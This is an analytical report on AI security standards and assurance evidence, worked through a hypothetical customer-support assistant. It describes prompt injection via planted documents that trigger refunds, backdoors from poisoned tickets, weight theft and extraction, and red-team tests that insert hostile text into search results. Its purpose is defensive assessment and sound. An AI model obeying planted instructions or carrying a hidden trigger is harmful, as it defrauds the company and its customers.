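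The first condition may leave gaps for the support assistant, however. Its best protection against T3 is a spending limit in ordinary payment software, and a thief could carry out T5 with an ordinary storage password. AISVS may cover neither, so the company would also need a general software security standard. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard, a consultant at the assessment firm LRQA, recommends the standard as practical and testable, but a testable requirement does not necessarily help. An objective check could confirm that a filter is installed without showing that it works.

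### Where the line breaks for T3 and T5

ETSI's standard and NIST's overlays make a useful pair to follow in detail, because one is a finished list of requirements and the other is an explicit but unfinished mapping from attacks:

| Threat and framework | Where the threat appears | Control | What an assessor could inspect | Where the line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3 in ETSI's standard | The introduction names indirect prompt injection | Minimum permissions; checks on data and inputs | The list of permissions and the risk assessment | No provision asks for a test with planted documents |
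| T3 in NIST's overlays | NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Least privilege, which covers AI agents' access | The access rights of the assistant's account | The outline is for predictive AI; the relevant volumes are still to come |
| T5 in ETSI's standard | One provision mentions reverse engineering; another mentions weights that "could be confidential" | Access control; limits on queries; "proportionate protections" | Access settings and query limits | Nothing defines "proportionate" |
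| T5 in NIST's overlays | The control against exfiltration carries five attack codes | Checks on what leaves the system | Results of tests for exfiltration | NIST sets no pass mark and concentrates on leaks through use of the model |

T5 shows how much a vague requirement can leave to interpretation. Suppose the tuned model has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, for a total of 16 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief with the storage password could copy it in about two minutes. A small firm might consider it "proportionate" to have an alert that someone reads the next morning, but the thief would already have the weights by then. A trial theft would provide better evidence. The company gives a tester an employee's login and accepts the control only if the tester can't get the file out.

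Model extraction is the slower route, in which an attacker imitates the model from its answers. Limiting queries per account protects against this only if the company also controls how many accounts an attacker can open. If a good imitation takes a million answers and each account can get 200 a day, an attacker needs 100 days with 50 accounts but only one day with 5,000. The company would therefore have to show an assessor how it stops people from opening accounts in bulk, as well as the setting that limits each account.

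Neither framework deals fully with forgotten copies of model weights. NIST assigns its exfiltration control to deployment and maintenance because it assumes that ordinary IT measures may prevent theft during training. But T5 begins as soon as training ends, when a copy of the weights may still be on the training server. When a company retires a system, ETSI requires it to securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". The heading mentions disposal of models, but this provision does not name the weights. It would therefore help for the company to keep its own list of every copy and show the assessor that each one has been deleted.

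### Which controls should come first?

*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, groups controls into 15 families and shows which apply during design, development, deployment and operation. Eleven of the families apply in all four stages, so the overview gives little help to a small company that cannot introduce every control at once and must decide where to start.

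RAND therefore also ranks the controls within each stage. It takes the threats and vulnerabilities listed by OWASP and by BIML, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, and scores each control by a weighted sum of the threats. In its simplest form, such a score is

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*a*<sub>n</sub>

where *w* is the weight of a threat, and *a* is 1 if the control addresses that threat and 0 if it doesn't. A control ranks highly if it addresses many threats or a few heavily weighted ones.

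Suppose the support company can afford one of two controls this month. A text filter would screen new tickets and documents, and so address T2 and T3. A storage lock would restrict who can read the weights, and so address T5. The weights here are invented:

| | Weight of T2 | Weight of T3 | Weight of T5 | Score of the text filter | Score of the storage lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager worried about fraud | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
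| A manager worried about theft | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Changing one weight from 4 to 6 reverses the order. The result also depends on how the lists divide up the threats. If poisoning appeared in both OWASP's and BIML's lists and nobody merged the two entries, the text filter would score 7 and come first even for the second manager. A threat on neither list effectively has a weight of zero. OWASP's 2025 Top 10 had no separate heading for model theft, so a ranking based on it alone could undervalue the storage lock.

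A simple sum like this also treats weak and strong controls as equal. Nasr and colleagues found that filters in particular tend to fail against adaptive attacks. If the company's filter stops 30% of attacks and its storage lock stops 90%, the first manager's scores become 1.5 for the filter and 3.6 for the lock, so the lock ranks well ahead. To make this correction, the company needs test results for its own controls, which it may not have when deciding what to buy.

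RAND acknowledges that an organisation's own risks and existing controls may change the order, and offers the ranking as a starting point, which seems the right use for it. The lists also change. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new Top 10 for language-model applications in September, along with a standard for controlling agents, so anyone using a ranking should check which editions it is based on.

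### Can a company satisfy the list and miss its main threat?

Control lists have advantages. A customer choosing between two suppliers can ask both about the same 72 provisions, and an auditor can work through them in a predictable time. Evidence may also be reusable, because ETSI has mapped its provisions to the AI Act, NIST's profile and Singapore's guidelines. ETSI expects the standard to lower the cost of compliance, which is plausible, though it gives no figures.

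The objection is that a list gives equal space to threats that are not equally important to a particular company. Suppose the support company meets every one of ETSI's 72 provisions except the one on permissions. It would be 99% compliant, but a planted document could trigger a refund of any size. The same problem could remain even if the company met all 72. The assistant needs permission to issue refunds to do its job, so somebody could write a poor risk assessment, approve unlimited refunds and mark the provision as met.

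The danger of mistaking a mapping for evidence is greater when a company assesses itself. RAID-AI, a free tool released in October 2026, helps organisations prepare for ransomware attacks on their AI systems. Poireault (2026) reports in *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* that users rate their own controls from zero to five, and the tool does not verify the answers. It also maps the controls to two security frameworks and lets users map attacks with ATLAS and other catalogues. This can help a team find its weaknesses in a workshop, but an outsider could easily mistake a dashboard of these mappings for evidence and forget that the scores are users' own opinions.

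ETSI's standard partly answers the objection by requiring developers and operators to analyse the threats to their own systems and apply controls to the risks they find. A company that did this well would discover T3. However, the standard's examples of attacks that threat modelling should address are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, and a hurried team might consider only those. Longer catalogues have gaps too. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists each cover "only slices" of the risks. Cisco had a reason to stress this because it was introducing its own, broader framework, but the gap over model theft in OWASP's 2025 list supports the point.

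Profiles and overlays address this more systematically by adapting the priorities or the selection of controls in a shared catalogue to how an organisation uses AI. A recruiter that screens CVs and a factory that predicts breakdowns can start from different controls, while their auditors still use the same control names and numbers. Organisations keep much of the comparability of a list and spend less effort on irrelevant threats.

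It only moves part of the problem, though. NIST chooses the uses, and a company whose assistant pays out money may have different concerns from the company NIST had in mind. The overlays also assume that an organisation already runs a cybersecurity programme with NIST's moderate set of controls, which many small firms do not. They are also optional, and NIST tells organisations in its answers to common questions to borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them. Tailoring requires that freedom, but a company that has not recognised T3 could leave out the control it needs.

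The support company can guard against this by adding two columns to whichever list it adopts, one for which of T1 to T5 each control addresses and one for the result that would show the control had failed. For ETSI's provision on permissions, it would enter "T3" and "any refund above €200". If the only control listed for T5 is "proportionate protections", the company has to write the evidence requirement itself.

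## Can one framework join the three kinds of evidence?

Writing evidence requirements from scratch is a lot of work for a company with one chatbot. Such a company would benefit from a framework that already linked each threat to a check on the files, a test of the model's behaviour and a written record. The most explicit attempt at this is the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, which Nathanson and colleagues developed through three pilot studies.

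### From a questionnaire to a scanner

The first pilot, Smurf, produced the ten-category bill of materials. The published version has 61 fields, from number of parameters to environmental impact. None is for a hash or signature, so a company could complete the form without showing that the form described the model on its server. People also had to fill in the form by hand, which the team considered unsustainable at scale.

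For the second pilot, the team tried the form on OPAL, the laboratory's internal platform for language models, and completed it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Nathanson and colleagues drew five lessons:

- *Ask for facts that someone can verify.* Many of the original questions had no public answer.
- *Tie each question to a threat.* For example, a question about hashes addresses supply-chain risk, and one about query limits addresses model theft.
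- *Separate developers from deployers.* The support company can describe its own servers but can't explain how someone else trained the base model.
- *Collect files that a program can read.* A list of installed software with version numbers is easier to check than a paragraph about it.
- *Help the reviewer.* Each question should come with the reason for asking it, an example of a good answer, and the action the reviewer should take.

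Guidance for the reviewer would be particularly useful for T3. Next to the question "Who can add files to the document store?", the form might list "only named employees" as a good answer and include an instruction to try uploading a file from a customer's account.

In the third pilot, the team replaced the questionnaire with automated scans that check a model against known threats. This became AIRS.

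### What AIRS records

AIRS covers 22 threats in eight groups, which Nathanson and colleagues aligned with ATLAS. The threats include poisoned training data, files that run code when loaded, altered weights, hidden triggers and leaks of personal data. An evaluator can look for all of them using only the model's files, by inspecting the files or running the model in isolation.

The results go into 41 fields, each marked "must", "should" or "may":

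| Category | Must | Should | May | Example of a field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and release integrity | 5 | 5 | 0 | Hash of every file |
| Packaging and serialization safety | 3 | 6 | 1 | Formats that the loading program accepts |
| Structure and adapters | 0 | 8 | 0 | Hash of each adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour |
| Runtime probes | 0 | 3 | 5 | Results of a search for backdoors |
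| Evaluation and disclosure | 0 | 3 | 2 | Summary of benchmark scores |

The paper has one table of threats and another of fields, but neither has a column that links the two, so readers have to match them up themselves. For three of the threats, a reasonable match would be:

| Threat | Fields | Artefact | Result in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file runs code when loaded (T1) | Loader policy, format scan and load outcomes, all "must" | Signed record of each attempt to load a file | The loader blocked an unsafe file |
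| Someone alters the weights (T1) | Hash list, "must"; checksums and statistics for blocks of weights, "should" | Comparison of hashes | The loader rejected an altered file |
| The model has a backdoor (T2) | Backdoor probe results, "should" | The triggers that testers tried and how often each worked | None reported |

All eight "must" fields concern identity and packaging. A company can therefore complete the mandatory part of AIRS without testing the model's behavior, and a model with a backdoor from poisoned tickets would pass.

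The mandatory fields don't fully cover T1 either, because signatures and evidence of the publisher's identity are only recommended ("should"). Mithril Security could have filled in all eight fields truthfully for the altered model it uploaded under a lookalike name.

Keeping the behavioural tests optional makes sense because Nathanson and colleagues consider their probes too immature for deciding whether to accept a model, and a compulsory but unreliable test could give false reassurance. But the manager should then read "must" as "a program can reliably produce this", since some of the optional fields deal with more serious threats than the required ones.

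### The trial

Nathanson and colleagues ran the scans on a four-bit quantized version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The loading program accepted the genuine file and rejected two attack files the team had prepared. One was in a format that can run code, and the other differed from the original by a single byte.

Both refusals were expected, since any working hash check detects a changed byte. The more useful result is that the program enforced the rules and wrote a signed record of the outcome by itself. The support company could use the same method to produce its hash log for T1.

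The behavioural evidence is much weaker. It comes from a *contamination* probe, a membership-inference test that tries to detect texts the model was trained on, such as questions from a benchmark later used to evaluate it. The probe scores each text by the probability the model assigns to it. The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen contaminated item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

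| Run | AUC | Share detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.512 | 0.267 |
| Contaminated | 0.646 | 0.500 |

The table of results gives the sample size as 30 but not how many items were contaminated. A standard approximation for the uncertainty, with *n* items of each kind and an AUC of *A*, is

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*<sub>1</sub> + *Q*<sub>2</sub> − 2*A*²)] / *n*²

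Here *Q*<sub>1</sub> = *A*/(2 − *A*) is the estimated chance that two contaminated items both outscore one clean item, and *Q*<sub>2</sub> = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) is the estimated chance that one contaminated item outscores two clean ones. If there were 15 items of each kind, the 95% interval for 0.646 would run from about 0.45 to 0.85, so the probe might be no better than chance. With 30 of each, it would run from about 0.51 to 0.79.

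Thirty items of each kind is more likely, because a detection rate of exactly 0.500 is impossible with 15 contaminated items. Even so, if the two runs were independent, their AUCs would differ this much by chance about one time in five. To measure the AUC to within 0.05, the team would have needed roughly 230 items of each kind.

The control result is also odd. Nathanson and colleagues don't describe the control, but if it compared two sets of clean items, the probe should have flagged about 5% of one set, which is one or two items out of 30. It flagged eight (27%), which would happen by chance only about one time in 80. The two sets may have differed in some other way, such as topic, and a similar difference could also explain part of the 50% in the contaminated run.

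It isn't clear that these figures describe GPT-OSS-20B. The table doesn't include a model name, and OpenAI has not published the training data that would show which texts the model had seen. A hash beside the figures would have identified the model the team tested.

For T2, the support company would gain little from a perfect contamination probe, because it would show which tickets the model had trained on, which the company already knows. A backdoor probe would be more relevant. Nathanson and colleagues mention backdoor probes in their abstract but report no results from them.

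### Were the unseen texts really unseen?

An appendix describes the contamination probe in more detail, using OLMo-7B-Instruct, which suits this kind of test because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. Nathanson and colleagues treated two datasets as seen by the model and two as unseen, then compared the probability the model gave to a word in each item. The scores for seen and unseen data overlapped heavily, and they concluded that the probe was a weak indicator.

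Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 7B Instruct* confirms that the model was trained on both "seen" datasets, one of which was Tülu 2, a collection of fine-tuning examples. It is less certain that the model was not trained on the "unseen" datasets.

The first is a version of Tülu 3, the successor to Tülu 2. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), about 97,000 of the 939,344 fine-tuning prompts in the original Tülu 3 collection, or about 10%, came from two sources that earlier Tülu collections had also used. The actual overlap may be smaller, because one source, FLAN, is a large compilation and the two collections could contain different samples of it. *DynamixSFT* (2025) lists about 7,000 items from the other source, OpenAssistant, in each collection, so many of those may be the same. Nathanson and colleagues used a later variant of Tülu 3, whose contents may differ.

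The other "unseen" dataset is the text Ai2 collected to train the next generation, OLMo 2. *OLMo 2 (November 2024) Pretraining set* (2024) lists 38 million documents from a collection of academic papers and 6.17 million from Wikipedia. Dolma, the collection behind the original OLMo, had 38.8 million papers and 6.2 million Wikipedia pages, according to *OLMo* (2024). The two sets of documents are probably almost the same. OLMo trained on a sample of about three quarters of Dolma, so it had probably seen most of them.

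Papers and Wikipedia make up only about 1.4% of the documents in the "unseen" dataset. Nearly all the rest are web pages. Dolma is also mostly web pages, and both collections draw on the same public archive, Common Crawl. Further overlap is therefore likely, but the published counts don't show how much.

Mislabelled items make a probe look worse than it is. If a share *q* of the "unseen" items had been in the training data, and the model scored them like the other seen items, a true AUC of *A* would appear as (1 − *q*)*A* + 0.5*q*. An AUC of 0.80 would drop only to 0.77 if *q* were 10%, but to 0.65 if *q* were 50%.

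The probe may also look better than it is because it could separate some items by their style. The "seen" items were mostly conversations and instructions, while one "unseen" dataset was mostly web pages. Nathanson and colleagues were right to be cautious, but their experiment can't show how weak the probe is. The support company could run a fairer test by setting aside a random tenth of its tickets before fine-tuning, since those tickets would differ from the rest only by chance.

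A second probe compared several answers to the same prompt. The answers varied less when the model had seen the prompt in training, as one would expect if it was reciting from memory. The study was small, and Nathanson and colleagues call it illustrative.

### Does AIRS fit into a bill of materials?

Nathanson and colleagues want AIRS to extend existing bills of materials instead of competing with them, so they compared its fields with those of the two dominant formats. They report a strong overlap with SPDX 3.0 and a minimal one with CycloneDX 1.6.

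The paper's appendix does not support such a sharp contrast. It compares 26 fields and lists nine matches for SPDX and seven for CycloneDX. Among the eight "must" fields, CycloneDX has five matches and SPDX has four, because the table lists a place for file hashes only in CycloneDX.

Some of the entries also look wrong. SPDX could record a hash for each file long before version 3.0, and *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* explains that its AI profile builds on the existing core and software profiles. The table also lists no CycloneDX match for benchmark summaries or metrics, although CycloneDX model cards have supported test results since version 1.5. Correcting these three entries would bring the totals to ten for SPDX and nine for CycloneDX, so the support company has little reason to choose between the formats based on these totals.

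The table is more useful for showing what both formats lack. It marks 14 fields as having no counterpart in either, including the loader policy and all the probe results. A test result that has no place in a bill of materials ends up in a separate file, and people can easily lose track of which model version it describes. Nathanson and colleagues propose a new type of record for the settings, prompts and results of each scan.

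Developers could extend existing software to produce such records. The generator that Pepe and colleagues built for SPDX 3.0 has a plugin interface, so they could add a scanner without changing the core program. SPDX would still need an agreed way to express what the scanner found.

### What AIRS leaves out

Nathanson and colleagues exclude tools, retrieval and agents, and acknowledge that this understates the risk from a whole system. For the support assistant, this exclusion removes T3 entirely. T5 is also missing, because the 22 threats do not include theft of the weights, although the lessons from the second pilot linked model theft to licences and query limits.

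AIRS also drops most of the governance documentation it was meant to connect with the other two kinds of evidence. The Smurf form included a model's purpose, its owner's contact details and its harmful uses. None of the 41 fields in AIRS covers these, or records who accepted a risk or why. The team preferred facts that outsiders could verify, and outsiders can't verify a model's purpose by scanning its weights. AIRS therefore joins two of the three kinds of evidence, and only for one component of the assistant.

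Nathanson and colleagues also decline to combine the fields into a single risk score, which they think would be misleading across different uses. They suggest *profiles* that weight the categories differently for each use, with an analysis of how much the weights affect the result. A model with clean files but no backdoor test might be acceptable for summarising public news but not for issuing refunds. They have not yet designed any profiles, so the support company would have to choose its own weights.

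*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It uses fixed rules, aligned with ATLAS, to turn evidence about controls into a risk rating, so two auditors with the same evidence about the assistant would always reach the same rating. However, a bad rule would lead every auditor to the same wrong rating. For example, if a rule lowered the rating for T3 whenever a filter was installed, they would all underestimate the threat.

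### Extending the record to the whole system

Later work has begun to fill the gap around tools and agents. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) notes that AIRS covers only the model. The paper offers a complementary record of a deployed agent's authority, tools, memory and approval boundaries, and refers to other bills of materials for the components themselves. The support assistant's record might show that it can issue refunds and the amount at which a person must approve them.

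*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar "agent bill of materials". It would include a hash of the system prompt and the permissions of each server that provides tools, but no software exists to produce it. A tool called kBs-aibom does produce bills of materials for live agents and retrieval systems. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), it labels each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. These labels fit the first lesson of the OPAL pilot because they let a reader distinguish what the publisher stated from what the tool inferred.

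Other projects focus on training. *AgentRiskBOM* describes AIBoMGen, which generates a signed bill while a model is training, so nobody has to reconstruct the details later. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) would use one bill to cover the model, software, dataset references, descriptions of how the datasets were transformed, and cryptographic links. The bill would not contain the raw data, so the support company could share it without exposing its customers' tickets.

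All of these are mainly inventories. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) comes closest to AIRS in joining an inventory with evidence of behaviour. To assess whether an attacker could exploit a known flaw, it uses the list of components, logs of what the system does as it runs, and the limits that the system's environment enforces.

Suppose researchers find a flaw in the software that opens PDF attachments for the assistant. The bill of materials shows that the company has the flawed version. The logs show whether the assistant ever uses the affected function, and the enforced limits show whether an attacker who exploited it could reach the network. The company can then start with the flaws that endanger it, instead of treating every known vulnerability as equally urgent.

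| | AIRS | Execution-bound advisories |
|---|---|---|
| What the inventory covers | The files of one model | Software, models, prompt templates, tools and document indexes |
| Evidence of behaviour | Probes of the model in isolation | Logs from the running system |
| Poisoning and other attacks on training | Included, though with little test evidence | Excluded, unless they leave something that can run as code |
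| Tools and retrieval | Excluded | Included |

Unlike AIRS's probes, the logs record only what has happened so far, and an attacker may do something new. Even if the assistant hasn't used the flawed PDF function for a month, a customer could send a file tomorrow that triggers it. A network block is better evidence because it works whether or not anyone has tried the attack before.

Neither framework includes the most direct test for T3, which is to give the assistant a hostile document and see what it does. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) describes how to do this with AIRA, a research assistant that draws on company data and the web. The testers insert hostile text directly into the search results, then examine AIRA's summary of its sources, its reflection on that summary and its final report. They can therefore see at which stage an attack stops working,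 and they don't need to alter any real documents.

This method would help the support company find where to add a check, but it skips the first two steps of T3, which are getting a document into the store and having the search software retrieve it. So the assistant could fail the test badly even though no outsider can add documents, or do well while customers' attachments enter the store unnoticed.

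One framework that covered all of this would be very large, and the Smurf pilot suggests it would be hard to keep complete. The "Assurance Spine" in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* is a more practical model. It accepts signed build records and bills of materials from other tools, but does not automatically treat any of them as proof that the system meets a requirement or that a person authorised something.

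The support company could do this on a small scale with one index for each release of the assistant. The index would list the hashes of the tuned weights, the system prompt and the payment software, and link to the file checks, the attack tests and the manager's approval. Each of those records would have to include the same hashes. If the company fine-tuned the model again and someone attached last month's backdoor test, a simple program could reject the test because the hash of the weights would no longer match.

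## Who is responsible at each stage, and what falls between them?

The index for each release is complete only if several people send their records to whoever keeps it. For the support assistant, these people include the base model's developer, who has probably never heard of the company, and the staff who run the document store, who may not think of themselves as working on AI. Evidence tends to go missing when it has to pass between organisations or between professions.

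### Roles by organisation

A typical chain has a data supplier, a model developer, a firm that fine-tunes the model, a deployer that builds it into a product and an operator that runs the product. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is voluntary, gives most of the security duties to three roles:

- *Developers* create or adapt a model or system.
- *System Operators* embed or deploy it in their own infrastructure.
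- *Data Custodians* control who may use the data that the system needs, and keep that data intact.

Two more groups, end-users and affected entities, are mainly people the others should inform and protect. ETSI kept these definitions almost word for word in EN 304 223, but added ongoing maintenance to the System Operator's role. It also linked the roles to the EU's AI Act. A System Operator can be a "deployer" under the Act and, if it changes the system, also a "provider", which has heavier duties.

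One organisation can hold several roles. The support company holds all three, because it adapts a model, deploys the result and controls the tickets. AI News gives the example of a financial firm that fine-tunes an open-source model to detect fraud, which makes it both a Developer and a System Operator. A firm can easily overlook one of its roles. Even the British code's own examples describe an organisation that creates an AI system for in-house use as only a Developer, although under the code's definition it would also be a System Operator if it deployed the system.

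According to the same list, firms that offer or sell models without developing or deploying them are probably outside the code's scope, although two other government codes may cover them. A public collection of models might fall into this group, and the tampered file in T1 could enter through such a collection.

Under the hand-over provisions of ETSI's standard, a developer "shall" publish hashes and tell operators about threats it cannot resolve, but only "should" pass on its documentation and test findings. A developer could therefore meet the requirements and still leave the support company with a genuine file but no test results.

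Other papers divide the roles differently. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, separates the party that fine-tunes a model from the one that trained it, and expects the fine-tuner to record the fine-tuning and later drift in the model's behaviour. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) counts firms that customise a model as deployers, and notes that they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. A contract that assigns a duty to "the deployer" should therefore specify which company that is.

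### Roles by profession

At the support company, machine-learning engineers, security engineers and compliance staff can all call the assistant "tested" and mean different things. An engineer who fine-tuned the model may mean that it did well on tickets held back from training. A security engineer would mean that someone attacked it, and a compliance officer would mean that a signed test report exists. All three could be true of an assistant that pays out in response to any planted document.

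The boundaries between professions also vary. *SecMLOps* (2026), a scheme for securing machine-learning systems in production, assigns regulatory compliance, security assessments and incident response to one role, although these would be separate jobs in many firms. Appel reports that practitioners often fail to distinguish machine-learning security from ordinary IT security, and so may overestimate established measures. For example, a security engineer might consider the ticket archive safe because it is encrypted, even though the poisoned tickets in T2 arrive through the normal complaints form.

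The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models divides responsibility in another way, by what each person must answer for. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains that Measure 8.1 requires providers to define and allocate four responsibilities. The measure covers only the most advanced models, but the support company could borrow the idea:

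- *Risk oversight*: the board asks whether the company is managing the assistant's risks.
- *Risk ownership*: the manager who approves the launch decides what to do about T1 to T5, and answers for the result.
- *Risk support and monitoring*: security and compliance staff help the manager and watch for changes.
- *Risk assurance*: someone who did none of this work tells the board whether it is adequate.

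Providers must describe in their safety frameworks how they allocate responsibility. Under Measure 8.2, they must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission's report interprets the measures by their wording, context and purpose, and compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which needs the most clarification, and adds a checklist for it. The measure still needed clarifying more than a year after the code appeared, so even large developers may have been unsure who should do what.

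Measure 8.1 covers roles within one company, while ETSI's roles mostly distinguish between companies. The support company needs both because some of its evidence has to come from outside the company and some from its own staff.

### The support assistant, stage by stage

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses a responsibility assignment matrix, which sets the people involved against the stages of the lifecycle. It leaves the cells blank because the answers may differ between systems. For the support assistant, they might look like this:

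| Stage | Threats that arise | Who can produce the evidence | Who needs it | What they must hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Any route that the team overlooks | Product team and a security engineer | Everyone who later tests or approves the assistant | System diagram, list of threats, assumptions, refund limits |
| Data and training | T2; personal data enters (T4); T5 begins | Data team for the tickets; machine-learning engineers for the fine-tuning | Whoever tests for backdoors and leaks | Hash and source account of each ticket; training settings; hash of the tuned weights |
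| Release | T1; T5 | The base model's developer, then the company's engineers for the tuned version | Whoever loads the files | Signed list of hashes; test results that identify the version; known weaknesses |
| Deployment | T3; T5 | Payment engineers, the document store's owner and infrastructure staff | Security tester and the approving manager | Tests of the refund limits; list of who can add documents; access settings for the weights |
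| Operation | T3, T4 and T5; a backdoor from T2 takes effect | Infrastructure and customer-support staff | Security engineers, and whoever fine-tunes the model next | Logs of what the model read and did; notice of changes; reports of incidents |
| Retirement | T5; T4 if a copy survives | Infrastructure staff and the cloud provider | The manager and the data-protection officer | List of every copy, with proof of deletion; list of cancelled access keys |

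In every row, somebody depends on a record that another person has to make and may gain nothing from making. For example, the data team has to do extra work to record the source account of each ticket, and the benefit goes to a tester in another department.

Small failure rates accumulate across stages. If each of the six stages has a 90% chance of passing on everything it should, and the stages are independent, the chance that nothing is lost is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53%.

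### The tests describe an older model

Suppose a developer publishes security tests of a base model whose weights have hash A. A company fine-tunes the model, producing weights with hash B, and hires a tester to attack the result. A week before launch, an infrastructure engineer quantizes the weights to fit them on a cheaper server. Customers now use a model with hash C, whose security nobody has tested.

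An engineer who quantizes a model after testing knows that the weights have changed, but not which test results depend on the old ones. The tester would know, but has already finished the job. ETSI's standard requires firms to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, and recommends a new security test after a "major" update. It doesn't define "major", and an engineer may well regard quantization as a way to save memory rather than a major update.

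The word "model" can also hide the change. The glossary in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the part of the EU code on the most advanced models, treats versions fine-tuned for different purposes as versions of the same model. This is sensible for a regulator considering the whole risk from a model, but a claim such as "the model resists data extraction" may leave the support company unsure which version the developer tested.

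Fine-tuning is likely to affect security. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing applications, cites a 2023 paper titled *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoor also varied greatly in strength between training runs on the same mix of data. Quantization may affect security less, but the company would have to test the quantized model to find out.

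The company's release index would expose the mismatch only if the engineer's conversion goes through the usual release process. The company should therefore stop anyone from replacing the weights on the live server by hand.

### The question goes to someone who cannot answer it

Suppose the company applies for insurance, and the form includes the question "Has your training data been checked for poisoning?" The compliance officer forwards the question to a machine-learning engineer, who has screened the tickets and replies "yes". The insurer takes this to cover all the data behind the assistant, including the web pages on which another organisation trained the base model. Nobody has lied, but the insurer now believes those pages were checked when no one has confirmed it.

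*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites work by Cobbe and colleagues on the "accountability horizon", the idea that a company can see little of the supply chain beyond the firms it has contracts with. The support company can see especially little because it downloaded the base model under a standard licence and may never have been in contact with the developer. The developer may in turn have bought data from somebody else.

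For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals about such problems. Ten described having to take third parties' compliance on blind faith. Participants were unsure who would be responsible if a firm bought training data that later caused trouble, and felt that even a site visit gave them no real way to trust a supplier's governance.

ETSI's standard only partly solves the problem. It requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, but merely recommends that they share this information with the firms that use the model. It also states that some of its provisions for developers are less applicable to open-source models. A System Operator that uses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, implement mitigating controls and share the documentation with end-users.

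This gives the support company a better answer for the insurer: "We screened our own tickets. We don't know whether the base model's data was screened, so our payment software limits every refund to €200." The insurer can use this answer to price the risk, even though it doesn't show that the base model is clean. The company couldn't give this answer on a form that accepts only "yes" or "no".

### Nobody asked the team that runs the document store

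The customer-support office set up the document store years before the assistant existed, so that staff could find policies and old correspondence. When the company builds the assistant, machine-learning engineers test the model and security engineers test the payment software. Both groups take the store for granted, and neither learns that the office uploads customers' attachments to it on Fridays.

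Research on AI security may encourage this oversight. Appel notes that researchers concentrate on securing models, while in practice a model is one part of a larger system. A team that copies its test plan from research papers will probably attack the model but not the office's upload routine.

Under ETSI's definition, the office is a Data Custodian because it controls data that the assistant needs to function, so it must keep an inventory of its assets and their connections. But the principles on threat modelling and testing apply primarily to Developers and System Operators. Another provision requires a developer to include in-house Data Custodians when it discusses what data a new system needs. That discussion could well bring up the Friday uploads, but only if someone realises that the support office should be invited.

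The office can also create the problem after launch. Suppose it opens the store to suppliers in May so they can upload their own price lists. The weights, the system prompt and the payment software are unchanged, so every hash in the company's index still matches. The assumption about who can add documents is now false, and the office had no reason to tell anyone. The company could prevent this by adding the store's list of authorised users to the index and having a program report any change to that list.

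### Who does the work in practice?

Companies put different people in charge of AI security. Security Magazine reports a 2025 survey by the security vendor Acuvity, which asked who leads it. Chief information officers came first with 29%, followed by chief data officers with 17% and infrastructure teams with 15%. Chief information security officers (CISOs), who usually lead other kinds of security, came fourth with 14.5%, so a supplier warning of a flaw can't assume that the CISO is the right person to contact.

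A formal structure does not settle who is responsible either. IANS Research's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) reports that half of organisations have set up an AI governance committee. But *2026 AI Survey Key Findings* (2026), from the security training organisation SANS, found that half of leaders believed their organisation had a formal AI governance programme, while practitioners disagreed. If the people who do the testing don't know of a programme, it is unlikely to be collecting their evidence.

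McCormack and colleagues' interviews help to explain why. Ten of the 15 participants said departments worked in isolation, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Some said departments did not want to be responsible for AI compliance, especially the paperwork, and thought another department should do it. Participants in non-technical jobs tended to think accountability lay with outside providers or the compliance department. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, all in Ireland and the UK, and interviewed no machine-learning engineers. The counts are therefore not estimates for the whole industry, although the attitudes are plausible.

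A lack of skills may matter as much as unclear ownership. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites earlier interviews with 28 organisations, which found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. Making such a team solely responsible for T2 would clarify ownership but would not produce a useful test.

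*The AI Security Gap*, an article from the IT audit and security association ISACA, suggests a good practical question: who can halt an AI-enabled process, under what conditions, and how quickly? Organisations that cannot answer promptly are probably less prepared than their policies imply.

### What the remedies cost

A *contractual evidence clause* obliges a supplier to hand over particular records, and it needs to be specific. "The supplier will provide appropriate security information" is nearly worthless. The support company could instead use "Five working days before any change to the refund limits, the supplier will send the test log for the new version." The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* advises that people who draft such contracts need to understand the models, the data sources and the intended use, so the company would have to pay for its engineers' time as well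 as a lawyer's.

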